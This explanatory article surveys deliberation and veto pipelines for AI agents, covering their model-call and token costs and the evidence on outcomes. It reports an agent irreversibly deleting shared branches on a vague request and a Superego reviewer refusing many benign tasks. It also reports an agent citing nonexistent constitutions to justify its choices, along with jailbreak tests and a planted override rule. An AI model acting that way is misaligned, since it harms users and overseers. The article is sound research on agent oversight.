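# Multi-stage deliberation and veto pipelines for AI agent decisions: their cost in model calls and their effect on outcomes

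## What a deliberation and veto pipeline is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool such as a command line or a database, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A deliberation and veto pipeline is a series of extra steps between choosing an action and carrying it out. Some steps produce further reasoning about the proposed action, some criticise it or compare it with a list of principles, and one or more may be able to stop it.

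Developers build such pipelines because an agent's mistakes can do permanent damage, such as deleting a database. This kind of review is already ordinary practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes it in its programming agent Claude Code as "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in that mode from 14 August 2026.

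### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. This is one model call, and its price depends on the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user.

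In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent asked to fix failing tests takes four passes through the loop. It runs the tests, reads two files, makes an edit and reruns the tests, then reports success. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. The base model is the model that proposes the actions, and the scaffold is all the software around it (prompts, tools, memory, any checks). The simplest scaffold runs every tool call the base model writes without checking it.

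### One request, handled twice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

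A full pipeline might handle the same request as follows. The base model proposes the same deletion, but the scaffold holds the command back. A second model call predicts that the branches will vanish for everyone on the team and that some may contain unmerged work. A third call criticises the plan because the user never mentioned the server. A fourth checks the plan against written principles, one of which forbids destroying other people's work without their consent. The pipeline can then run the command, send it back for revision so that it deletes only local branches whose work is already merged, or ask the user which branches they meant.

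Each of these steps is a stage, usually one model call or one fixed rule. A reviewer is a stage that judges a proposed action it did not propose itself. A conscience check is a reviewer that judges by moral principles or values, as the fourth call does here.

The pipeline Claude Code actually uses is shorter. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, without further review, and a language model classifier checks riskier ones. If the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person to step in.

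### Reasoning, advice and power

Stages differ in what they can do to a decision. The least powerful kind only adds reasoning. *Second Thought* (2026) describes an agent with parallel branches of thought, including one that recalls earlier constraints and another that rehearses the next steps. The full arrangement raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks from 48.7% to 52.0%, but the recall branch alone lowered it to 46.0%.

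Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, give this kind of stage a formal definition. Let *s* be the state of the outside world and *z* an internal operation such as planning or self-checking. The probability that the world moves to a state *s′* is then

T(s′ | s, z) = δ(s′ − s),

which means that the world stays exactly where it was. Internal deliberation uses up tokens and time and alters nothing outside. It follows that a reasoning stage can earn its cost only through the actions that come after it.

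The next step up is advice, where a critic raises objections that the agent may accept or ignore. The research agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) received 21 to 26 points of criticism per run and adopted most of them. The criticism improved how the agents measured and compared things, but it never changed which research question they chose. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) studies groups of models that solve mathematics problems, and finds that a precise critique from a reviewer does not guarantee that the other models will use it.

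Reviewers can have different kinds of power over an agent's proposed action. A veto stops the action, while an override replaces it with another. The reviewer in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) could approve a customer-service agent's tool call, replace it, or request more information from the customer.

Many vetoes are not final. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), rejects a proposal that fails its checks and lets the agent try again with feedback. It does this at most twice for a database change and once for an attempt to give up on the customer, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. JevAct can therefore make an agent reconsider, but it can't block an action that the agent keeps proposing. Claude Code also limits refusals, but it turns to a human when the agent reaches the limit.

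### Same model, other model, fixed rule

The simplest reviewer to build is the base model itself, called a second time with a different prompt. However, it may miss an error for the same reason the agent made it. *AgentHER* (2026) notes the extreme case, in which two calls to the same model with the same prompt at temperature 0 (the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the output) provide no real statistical independence. Withholding the agent's conversation from the reviewer is a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends a second agent with fresh context for code review, which it describes as less biased. Using a different model as the reviewer is a stronger remedy. In the data-generation pipeline in *AgentAbstain* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposes and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 validates, to reduce the tendency of related models to agree with each other.

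Fixed rules use no model. A developer can forbid a tool or attach a small program (a "hook") that runs before each tool call and may reject it. Rules take little compute, give the same result each time, and are hard to improve on for facts that a computer can look up. JevAct uses ordinary code to check dates, amounts and counts, and a separate judge model for questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. In one test, GPT-4.1 handled requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy. It succeeded on 50% of tasks without any gate, 68% with the code checks alone, and 72% with both the code checks and the judge. The test ran each of 50 tasks once, so the four-point difference from adding the judge is two tasks.

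All of this is distinct from reasoning inside a single call. Current models can reason at length before they answer, and Anthropic's documentation describes an "effort" setting that controls how much they do so. A prompt can also lay out an entire pipeline within one call. Bandara, Gore and colleagues do this in *Think Before You Act* (2026), which is unrelated to the JevAct paper of the same title. They instruct the agent to name its intended action, review the applicable rules, reason about whether the action is permitted, and then declare that it will proceed, correct itself or escalate. In their supermarket supply-chain example, an agent about to place a $45,000 order finds the rule that requires human approval above $10,000 and escalates.

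Bandara and colleagues argue that rules inside the agent's reasoning produce more consistent behaviour than outside enforcement. Their evaluation on that workflow covers only four scenarios, which is thin support, and they acknowledge that the same query can get different verdicts on different runs. Unlike a veto by separate software, which works whatever the base model writes, a self-imposed veto works only if the model follows the prompt.

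### Cost and effect

Anyone who adds stages to an agent can measure the overhead by counting calls, tokens and seconds. It is much harder to establish whether the stages improve what the agent does, because a pipeline adds computation, new prompts, new rules and usually a second chance to answer, and any one of these could be responsible for an improvement.

*Think Before You Act* tests this directly with a placebo version of JevAct's gate, which sent every database change back to the agent once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. With GPT-4.1, the placebo raised the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs only from 26% to 28%, compared with 40% under the real gate, so the reviewer's verdicts mattered for that model. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the placebo raised the share from 32% to 42%, exactly as much as the real gate did, so being told to look again was apparently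 enough.

### Flips and rerun noise

A flip, the basic unit for measuring a pipeline's effect, is a case where the final decision differs from the first proposal. A flip is helpful if it corrects an error and harmful if it introduces one. Without a standard of correctness, counting flips measures only how stable the decisions are, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) stresses about its own flip rate for AI judges.

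Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and its first proposal is right in 80 of them. The pipeline changes 12 decisions, correcting 7 that were wrong and making 5 wrong that were right. The final score is 82, a net gain of 2. It is true that the pipeline changed 12% of decisions, but that figure is a poor measure of its value. The 7 to 5 split is also weak evidence of any benefit. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 77% of the time. With 12 changes, the split would have to be at least 10 to 2 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

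Another problem is that a model may answer the same question differently on a second run, even without a pipeline. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models forced choices between values and repeated them at temperature 0; between 1.4% and 8.3% of the answers changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ran everyday moral conflicts three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1% of scenarios, and DeepSeek did so in 86.6%. At the first paper's rates, rerunning the 100 decisions without a pipeline would flip between one and eight of them. On average, such flips help as often as they hurt, since both runs come from the same system. But with eight flips, chance alone produces a net gain of two or more about 36% of the time.

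Agents can vary more between runs than models that answer single questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents and found that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate this variation, because rounding and batching in the hardware still introduce small differences, which grow as the agent acts on them.

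*CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a pipeline that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, shows how easily this noise can be mistaken for a real effect. Its developers removed stages that run after the ranking is complete and so cannot affect it, yet accuracy still changed by up to 2.4 points. The largest change came from removing the stage that writes the summary, and it could be misread as evidence that this stage made the diagnoses less accurate.

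Evaluators also need to define in advance what counts as a different decision. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents on repeated runs mostly pick the same tools in the same order but vary in the details they pass to them, and that this variation had no significant relation to success. For most tasks, a change in these details should not count as a different decision, but it should for a command that deletes branches, because the details determine which branches are deleted.

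### Controls

The simplest safeguard against mistaking noise for an effect is to run the unmodified system twice and compare the results. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did this before attributing changes in a model's choices to outside influences. On medical-style triage dilemmas, the rerun changed the results by 1.1 points and the influences changed them by 15.0, a gap that noise cannot explain.

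A replay test removes more of the noise. The experimenter records a proposal and everything that led up to it once, then passes that record through different reviewers, or through none. Replays need careful controls. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search agents choose their citations, the software rebuilt each recorded conversation with live search switched off, altered one element, and stopped if anything else had changed. Any difference between replays comes from the reviewers, though a reviewer that is itself a model can make different decisions when rerun on the same record.

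Replay stops at the decision, so it misses how a veto affects the rest of the run. A veto at step three changes what the agent reads at step four and may change how many steps it takes. Sawarni and colleagues therefore randomise within live runs. Their software randomly sends each proposed tool call either to review or straight to execution, and they compare the final task outcomes. The benefit depended heavily on the type of call reviewed. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points. For time and calculation tools as a group, the estimate was 1.8 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

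None of these designs shows that the pipeline was the best use of the computation. Showing that requires a same-budget control, in which a simpler method may use as much computation as the pipeline, for instance to reason longer or to take a majority vote over several independent answers. These comparisons also need repeated runs, because results can change between runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found that a plain web agent with the same number of steps could beat an augmented one in one run and lose to it in the next.

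A simpler method can sometimes do as well with far fewer model calls. The language-model stage in *CausalOdyssey* changed 176 answers from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong among 1,122 patients, a difference far beyond chance. But a small change to the underlying scoring formula, without a language model, reached about the same overall accuracy.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

The false-positive rate of a reviewer with a veto is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Its false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions it lets through, and its recall is one minus that rate. Both rates matter because a reviewer can get a false-negative rate of zero by blocking every action, or a false-positive rate of zero by blocking none.

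Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so mistaken vetoes can outnumber correct ones even when the reviewer's false-positive rate is low. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 acceptable actions and 10 unacceptable ones to a reviewer with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%. The reviewer stops 50 of the acceptable actions and 8 of the unacceptable ones, so roughly six in seven vetoes are mistaken. How much this matters depends on what happens after a veto. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code a mistaken block leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

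## Architectures modelled on conscience

Roboticists designed separate moral checks before anyone built agents on language models. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which sat between the software that chose an action and the hardware that performed it. Before the robot could fire, the governor compared the available facts about the target with written constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It allowed fire only if no constraint forbade it and at least one required it. It then searched for a weapon and a firing position that kept civilian harm proportionate. In one simulation it stopped an unmanned aircraft from attacking enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

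In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a "consequence engine" that ran each move open to a robot through an internal simulation and scored the results for the robot and for anyone nearby. It had no list of forbidden acts. A small robot with this engine left its course to head off another robot, which stood in for a person about to fall into a hole. When two of these stand-in robots approached the hole at once, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials, because it kept recomputing which one to rescue until it was too late.

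Both machines worked in settings simple enough for a programmer to write down every constraint or simulate every move. An agent built on a language model can receive almost any request, and the rules it should follow usually exist only as prose. Most designers of such agents have therefore kept Arkin's arrangement, which checks each proposed action against rules before the agent acts, but they use a language model to do the checking.

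### Before, during and after planning

Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024) place checks at three points in *TrustAgent*. Their "agent constitution" combines Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with practical rules for housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry, such as checking for drug interactions before prescribing. Before planning, the team trains the base model on the rules and on past plans paired with criticism. During planning, a small search model finds the five rules most relevant to each step, and the software adds them to the agent's prompt.

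After each proposal, a GPT-4 "safety inspector" reads the action, the steps so far and the retrieved rules. It decides whether each rule is relevant and then whether the action breaks it. If it finds a violation, it explains the problem and the agent revises. If the agent makes exactly the same mistake again, the software halts the task.

*Think Before You Act*, by Bandara and colleagues, describes a governance loop that keeps only the check during planning. A server stores the rules in four layers: global rules, workflow rules, rules for the individual agent, and temporary rules that switch on in situations such as a supplier failure. Before each call, software places the applicable rules in the agent's prompt, above a fixed instruction to go through the four stages. An action must satisfy every layer, and the higher layer takes precedence in a conflict. There is no separate reviewer, so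 only the agent can stop itself. If it chooses to correct itself, it repeats the loop with the revised action; if it escalates, a person decides.

### A reviewer with rules the user can choose

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) moves the check outside the agent to a separate Superego agent, named after Freud's term for the internalised moral overseer. The user selects "constitutions", such as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or suitability for schoolchildren, and sets how strictly each one applies on a scale from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A "universal ethical floor" contains prohibitions that no user setting can relax.

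The inner agent drafts a plan, and software intercepts it before the agent acts on it. The Superego model compares the plan with the floor and the chosen constitutions, then allows it, blocks it, proposes or makes a change, or asks the user for clarification. After a block, the software may send the inner agent the rule that the plan broke.

Watson and colleagues also outline a longer version for untrustworthy input. A "harm screener" first rejects obviously dangerous requests. A "helpful screener" then adds the user's preferences to the prompt, the inner agent works on the expanded prompt, and an evaluator watches its output and can halt it. They suggest small, fast models for the easier stages. They warn that layers of oversight can greatly increase cost and delay, but they report no call counts or timings for either version.

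### SAFi, before and after its redesign

SAFi is an open-source framework by Nelson Amaya, an IT director, who modelled its parts on Thomas Aquinas's account of the faculties of the soul. Amaya's descriptions differ on whether the part called Conscience evaluates a draft or an answer the user has already received, because they refer to different versions of SAFi.

In the 2025 paper *SAFi*, the Intellect (gpt-oss-120b) drafts an answer. The Will (Llama 3.3 70B) compares the draft with a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on recommending a particular stock, and returns "approve" or "violation". A violation ends the turn with a rejection message. An approved draft goes straight to the user. The Conscience (gpt-oss-20b) then scores it in the background, so in this version it cannot block anything.

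For each value *i*, the Conscience gives a score *s* of −1, 0 or 1 and a confidence *c*. A last part, the Spirit, uses arithmetic and no model. It adds up the scores, weighted by the importance *w* of each value and by a function φ that discounts low confidence, and rescales the sum to a mark from 1 to 10:

S = σ(Σ wᵢ sᵢ φ(cᵢ)).

The Spirit also keeps a running average μ of the weighted scores p, where pᵢ = wᵢsᵢ, and measures how far the latest turn departs from it:

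μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)pₜ, and drift = 1 − cos(pₜ, μₜ₋₁).

Here β sets how slowly the average changes, and drift runs from 0 (the usual pattern) to 2 (its exact opposite). The software converts these figures into a coaching note for the Intellect's next turn.

The mark can hide a violation of even the most heavily weighted value. For example, a financial assistant has a weight of 0.4 on the client's best interest and 0.2 each on prudence, transparency and objectivity, and it has satisfied all four so far. It then gives an answer that violates the client's interest outright but satisfies the other three values. At full confidence the weighted sum is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, which on a linear scale gives a mark of 6.4 out of 10. The violation does show up in the drift measure, which is 1.14.

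A copy of the project's README from January 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *SAFi*, describes the same order, with Conscience still running after the response is released. The only change is that the Will now requests a second draft before it blocks a response. According to the README, the whole process takes three to five seconds and costs about half a cent per interaction.

By June 2026 Amaya had rearranged the parts. *The Five Faculties* describes a fixed program that first scans the user's message for known attacks. The Will is now ordinary code that checks structure and forbidden content, and the Conscience now scores the draft before release, on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. If the combined score, from 0 to 1, falls below a default threshold of 0.5, the Intellect rewrites the draft once and the Conscience scores it again. If the conversion between the two scales is linear, the financial answer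 above would score 0.6 and pass. The new version can catch such a case with "hard gates", which block an answer without a rewrite if it outright violates a value the operator has marked as non-negotiable.

The newer accounts differ on what happens when the rewrite also scores badly. In *The Five Faculties*, which an AI marketing agent wrote and a human editor reviewed, the software releases the best available draft and records its low score, unless a critical ethical violation remains. In Amaya's *AI alignment is a systems architecture problem not a prompt problem*, the software halts and sends the user a redirect message. Conscience therefore has a true veto in Amaya's account, whereas in *The Five Faculties* it can only delay a low-scoring answer that has no such violation.

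### Deciding what is permitted before proposing

GRACE, a design by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, changes the order. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the agent then chooses among them, and a guard checks the choice:

Φ = MM(o), a′ = DMM(Φ, o), a = Guard(a′, Φ, o),

where *o* is what the system observes, Φ the set of permissible types of action, *a′* the proposal and *a* the action carried out. The decision-making module (DMM) contains the original agent, which can be of almost any kind. The moral module (MM) must use formal logic. Its rules take the form "this fact is a reason for that type of action", with a priority order for conflicts. If the guard rejects a proposal, it can send the decision back to the agent or suggest an alternative.

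Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the agent does nothing. A human overseer, the "moral advisor", objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds reporting such risks as a third rule and ranks it above privacy.

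The next message includes a request not to intervene. There is now a reason to report and a reason to respect the patient's wish, with no ranking between them, so the module marks both courses as permissible and leaves the choice to the agent. The guard can still reject the agent's call for help if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

The example shows that the base model still makes the moral decision where the ranking is incomplete, although the designers wanted to take that decision away from it. Someone or something must also translate a patient's message into facts such as "foreseeable harm" before the logic can run, and Jahn and colleagues allow neural components to help interpret observations.

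### Minimum calls per decision

The designs differ in how many model calls they need. The table counts one call for each stage that uses a language model and leaves out fixed code, TrustAgent's search model and one-off training.

| Design | Calls if the first proposal passes | Calls with one revision | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustAgent | 2 | 4 | The inspector, through a halt |
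| Governance loop | 1 | 1 or 2 | The agent, or a person after escalation |
| Superego, short version | 2 | 4 | The Superego, or the user if asked |
| SAFi, 2025 paper | 3, one of them after release | No revision | The Will |
| SAFi, January 2026 | 3, one of them after release | 5, one of them after release | The Will |
| SAFi, by June 2026 | 2 | 4 | Accounts differ |
| GRACE | At least 1 | At least 2 | The guard |

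A blocked answer in the 2025 version of SAFi costs two calls, because the later audit never runs.

### Comparisons with a model that lacks the rules

Watson and colleagues compared the Superego, with only its ethical floor active, against the inner agent alone. On HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak prompts meant to draw harmful answers from models, the share of harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 9.1% to 2.1% over almost 4,000 prompts. Harmful answers from GPT-4o fell from about 28 in 4,000 to one. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with tools, the refusal rate rose from 52.6% to 99.4% for Gemini and from 72% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.

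The early Superego refused about 75% of AgentHarm's benign tasks with Gemini and 52.3% with Sonnet 4, compared with roughly 5% and 2.3% for the models alone. Watson and colleagues then told it to stop judging whether the inner agent was technically able to do a task, which lowered Gemini's figure to about 50%, the lowest they report for that model. For Sonnet 4 they refined the wording further, for instance by telling the Superego to assume that users with access to an account are authorised to use it. Refusals of benign tasks fell to 2.27%, the same as for the model alone. Refusals of harmful tasks also fell, to 96.6%, so 6 of 176 got through. The 100% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version that also refused about half of the benign tasks.

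Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 of those refusals by hand and judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken. One "benign" task involved using gift cards in a way that looked like fraud. More seriously, they refined the rules on the same tasks they used for the final score. They added no rules for individual prompts but acknowledge that the new guidance matches AgentHarm's implicit standard of what is benign. A fresh set of tasks might produce more false positives.

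The baseline in all these tests is the bare model, with neither the ethical floor in its prompt nor a second call. The results show that rules and a reviewer together greatly increase refusals, but not whether the rules alone would have done the same. They are also weaker evidence about reviewing plans than the design suggests. In one example from Watson and colleagues, the Superego ruled on the user's request before the inner agent had written anything. In another, it let through a request to check a clinic's inbox for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and "confirm all paid ones via email", possibly because it had no information that the agent could send emails.

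### Comparisons with the same rules in the prompt

Hua and colleagues tested TrustAgent on 70 tasks, running each one twice. GPT-4 simulated the tools and scored the safety of each run from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). Adding the full pipeline raised the average score for all five base models, including from 2.15 to 2.56 for GPT-4 and from 1.22 to 2.02 for GPT-3.5. For the medical tasks, they also tested inspection and rules in the prompt separately, which allows a better comparison.

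| Base model | Bare model | Rules in prompt only | Inspector only | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.65 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 2.85 |
| Claude 2 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 2.43 | 2.72 |
| Claude Instant | 1.73 | 2.46 | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.15 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 2.83 |

For GPT-4, the strongest base model, rules in the prompt did at least as well as the full pipeline, and inspection alone did not help. For GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the inspector helped more than the rules did. But the inspector was always GPT-4, so the weaker agents gained a stronger model's judgement along with an extra stage, while GPT-4 gained only the extra stage. With so few tasks, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 mean little, and the table does not prove that inspection makes a strong agent less safe.

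The safety scores need qualifying because the inspector ends a task when the agent repeats an error, and an agent that stops early has fewer chances to do harm. Claude 2 averaged 3.78 steps with inspection alone and 5.70 with only the rules in the prompt. Hua and colleagues conclude that greater safety did not reduce helpfulness. Average helpfulness rose for every model, but GPT-4's fell from 1.90 to 1.24 on household tasks. Training on the rules before planning, which the researchers could try only with GPT-3.5, made no significant difference.

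*SAFi* compares its system with a baseline that has the full configuration of values and prohibitions in its prompt. The baseline is gpt-oss-120b, the model that also drafts SAFi's answers. The test used 100 prompts for each of two roles, a financial educator and a health guide. SAFi made the expected decision on 197 of the 200 prompts and the baseline on 176. Almost all of the gap came from "trap" prompts meant to draw out forbidden personal advice, where SAFi passed 78 of 80 and the baseline 58. For example, when a user asked how much house they could afford on a $75,000 salary, the baseline estimated $250,000 to $280,000.

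This is the best evidence among these systems that a separate check catches violations which the same rules in a prompt fail to prevent. It does not show whether the improvement came from making an additional call, using a different model, or giving that model only the task of judging. The comparison lacked a same-budget control in which gpt-oss-120b reread and corrected its own draft. The grading may also favour SAFi, since a blocked answer passes wherever the test expects a block, even if a careful general answer would have served the user better. The paper does not explain how it graded the baseline, which has no approve-or-block step.

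The benchmark tested the Will, and the Conscience played no part in approving or blocking anything. The paper nevertheless calls the loop between Conscience and Spirit the framework's key innovation. *The Five Faculties* later cites a 30-point advantage over "unguarded" baselines on adversarial prompts, which matches the result on the trap prompts for the financial role. The baseline in that test, however, had all the rules in its prompt. The result also comes from the old design, in which a language model did the blocking, so it can't be applied to a version in which the Will is ordinary code and the Conscience scores drafts.

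SAFi's README also reports a public challenge in which people tried to make the system break its rules. Two of the 1,435 interactions succeeded, both by getting a tutor to reveal the answer to a sum while refusing to give it. The Will blocked 20 attacks that had got past the Intellect, and these are the evidence for the veto. In the other 1,413 interactions, the first draft was acceptable or the attack failed without the Will blocking it, so the advertised success rate of 99.86% mostly reflects the base model and its prompt.

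### Tests without a comparison

Bandara and colleagues ran their governance loop ten times on each of the four supply-chain scenarios, varying the wording, and counted 38 correct decisions out of 40. They do not name the base model. The loop added an average of 0.65 seconds per action compared with an agent without governance. They made no other comparison with such an agent, and they did not test a model given the rules without the four-stage procedure. The accuracy figure therefore has no baseline and shows only that an agent can usually follow this procedure on these scenarios.

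The paper emphasises that all 19 escalations were justified, but the agent missed one of the 20 runs that called for escalation, the $45,000 purchase order. It never escalated in the 20 runs where it should not have, which is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. The scenarios also do little to test the layered rules. A global rule already requires human confirmation for every purchase order, so the $10,000 threshold in the workflow layer could not have changed the correct decision.

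Jahn and colleagues report no measurements for GRACE. They mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and plan to measure how much moral guidance reduces performance and increases computation.

### The case for separate faculties

The designers give reasons for separation that would hold even if it didn't raise benchmark scores. Jahn and colleagues argue that a single model which weighs its goals and moral limits together is hard to audit, because nobody can see which consideration decided a case. People affected by a decision have nothing specific to contest, and testers have to verify the whole system at once. In GRACE, by contrast, the moral module can determine after a bad action whether its own rules were wrong or whether the agent broke them and the guard failed to detect the violation. Amaya makes a similar argument based on network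 security, treating the language model as an untrusted device that receives no tools until a policy grants them. He also wants operators to be able to replace the model without rewriting the policy.

Being able to change values without retraining is an advantage. In the Superego experiment, a few edits in plain English cut refusals of benign tasks from about half to the level of the bare model. Editing a system prompt is just as quick, so this is more an argument against training values in than for adding a separate reviewer. The case for a separate veto depends on models failing to follow their prompts, as the SAFi baseline did on more than a quarter of the trap questions.

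The reliability of the audit trail depends on the component that writes it. GRACE records the steps of the derivation that produced the verdict, whereas a language model writes an explanation that may not match what drove its decision. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions for a picnic-planning task, the inner agent used only a few of them and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist.

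Editable values also give power to whoever edits them. Watson and colleagues planted a rule requiring the Superego to answer requests on a certain topic with a poem about trees. It complied at first but began to refuse after repeated attempts, which they interpret as a kind of suspicion. It complied again once they changed the ethical floor to permit such overrides. In 2018, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst had shown the same problem in robots. A small change to an ethical robot's code could make it compete with or act against the person it was supposed to help.

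## What each stage costs in calls, tokens and time

The conscience-style designs need one to three model calls per decision if the first proposal passes, and up to five if it fails. The calls, tokens and time used by a whole task depend on how often proposals fail and how much text each stage reads.

### Calls per decision

Suppose one pass through a pipeline takes *k* model calls, including the base model's own call to propose the action. A reviewer vetoes the first proposal with probability *v*, and the software then repeats the whole pass once. Every decision costs the first *k* calls, and a share *v* of decisions costs *k* more, so the expected number is

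k + vk = k(1 + v).

A pipeline with four calls per pass and a 20% veto rate averages 4.8 calls per decision. A task of 50 steps then takes 240 calls, compared with 50 for a plain agent. Of the 190 extra calls, 150 come from running the added stages and 40 from retries. A fifth stage would add 60 calls, and doubling the veto rate would add 40.

Allowing more retries adds few calls at this veto rate. If every attempt has the same chance of a veto, unlimited retries bring the average to k/(1 − v), or 5 calls. In practice an agent may keep making the same bad proposal, and then only a cap on retries ends the loop. If the veto comes from the second of the four stages, the software can skip the last two, and the average with one retry falls from 4.8 calls to 4.4.

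Many pipelines, including JevAct in *Think Before You Act*, check only some of an agent's steps. In one test on airline tasks with GPT-4.1, JevAct sent back an average of 0.38 proposals per task. With Claude Opus 4.6, it sent back an average of 0.08 per run, so retries added very few model calls.

A reviewer that judges each tool call separately can run more often than the agent's own model, because current models can request several tool calls in one reply. *KAIJU* (2026), which describes a software layer that decides which of an agent's tool calls may run, reports 3 to 9 model turns for 6 to 14 tool calls. Such a reviewer would run 6 to 14 times on those tasks.

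### Why reading grows faster than writing

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software usually sends the whole history again at every step. If the first prompt has *b* tokens and each step adds *g*, the total the model reads over *N* steps is

Nb + gN(N − 1)/2.

*KAIJU* points out that the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the first prompt is 5,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the model reads 862,500 tokens over a 50-step task and nearly 3 million over a 100-step task. If all four stages of the example pipeline read the full history, the 50-step task takes 4.14 million tokens, including retries.

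A reviewer can work without the full record, but trimming its input can remove information it needs. JevAct's judge reads the policy, the conversation, the tool results and the proposed call. On airline tasks, 41% of these inputs exceeded 8,192 tokens, the longest input its developers had validated for their smaller judges. The middle-sized judge missed more invalid calls on long inputs.

Debate has a second source of growth. With *n* agents and *R* rounds it takes nR calls, and each agent also reads the others' answers. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) counts tokens for the standard version, in which every agent receives all *n* answers from the previous round along with the question. If the question has *q* tokens and each answer has *a*, then

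tokens written = nRa, and tokens read = nRq + (R − 1)n²a.

If a question is 200 tokens long and each answer is 300, three agents debating for three rounds make 9 calls, write 2,700 tokens and read 7,200. With ten agents, the same three rounds take 30 calls, with 9,000 tokens written and 66,000 read. The number of calls rises a little more than threefold, while the number of tokens read rises more than ninefold.

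Some versions send each agent the whole discussion so far instead of only the last round. The factor (R − 1) then becomes R(R − 1)/2, so the number of tokens read grows with the square of both the number of agents and the number of rounds. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports 59,500 tokens for three agents and five rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

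The extra tokens in a debate are mostly input. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent answers from the same small open-weight models. Both methods make nine calls. Debate produced 6% more output tokens, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, counting input and output, and took 1.6 times as long, with no gain in average accuracy.

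Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten agents and shortened each answer to 140 tokens before passing it on. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of Qwen2.5-7B read 15,812 tokens per problem in debate, compared with 3,060 when each copy only revised its own answer. They wrote about 2,400 tokens in either case. One round of debate should add 12,600 tokens of reading, since each of the ten agents reads 140 tokens from each of nine peers. The measured difference is about 12,750, so the figures appear to cover one round, and a complete three-round debate would use more tokens.

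### Tokens and money

Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and much less for input tokens read from a cache. The cache stores the processed form of a recent prompt, so later calls that begin with the same text don't have to process it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads.

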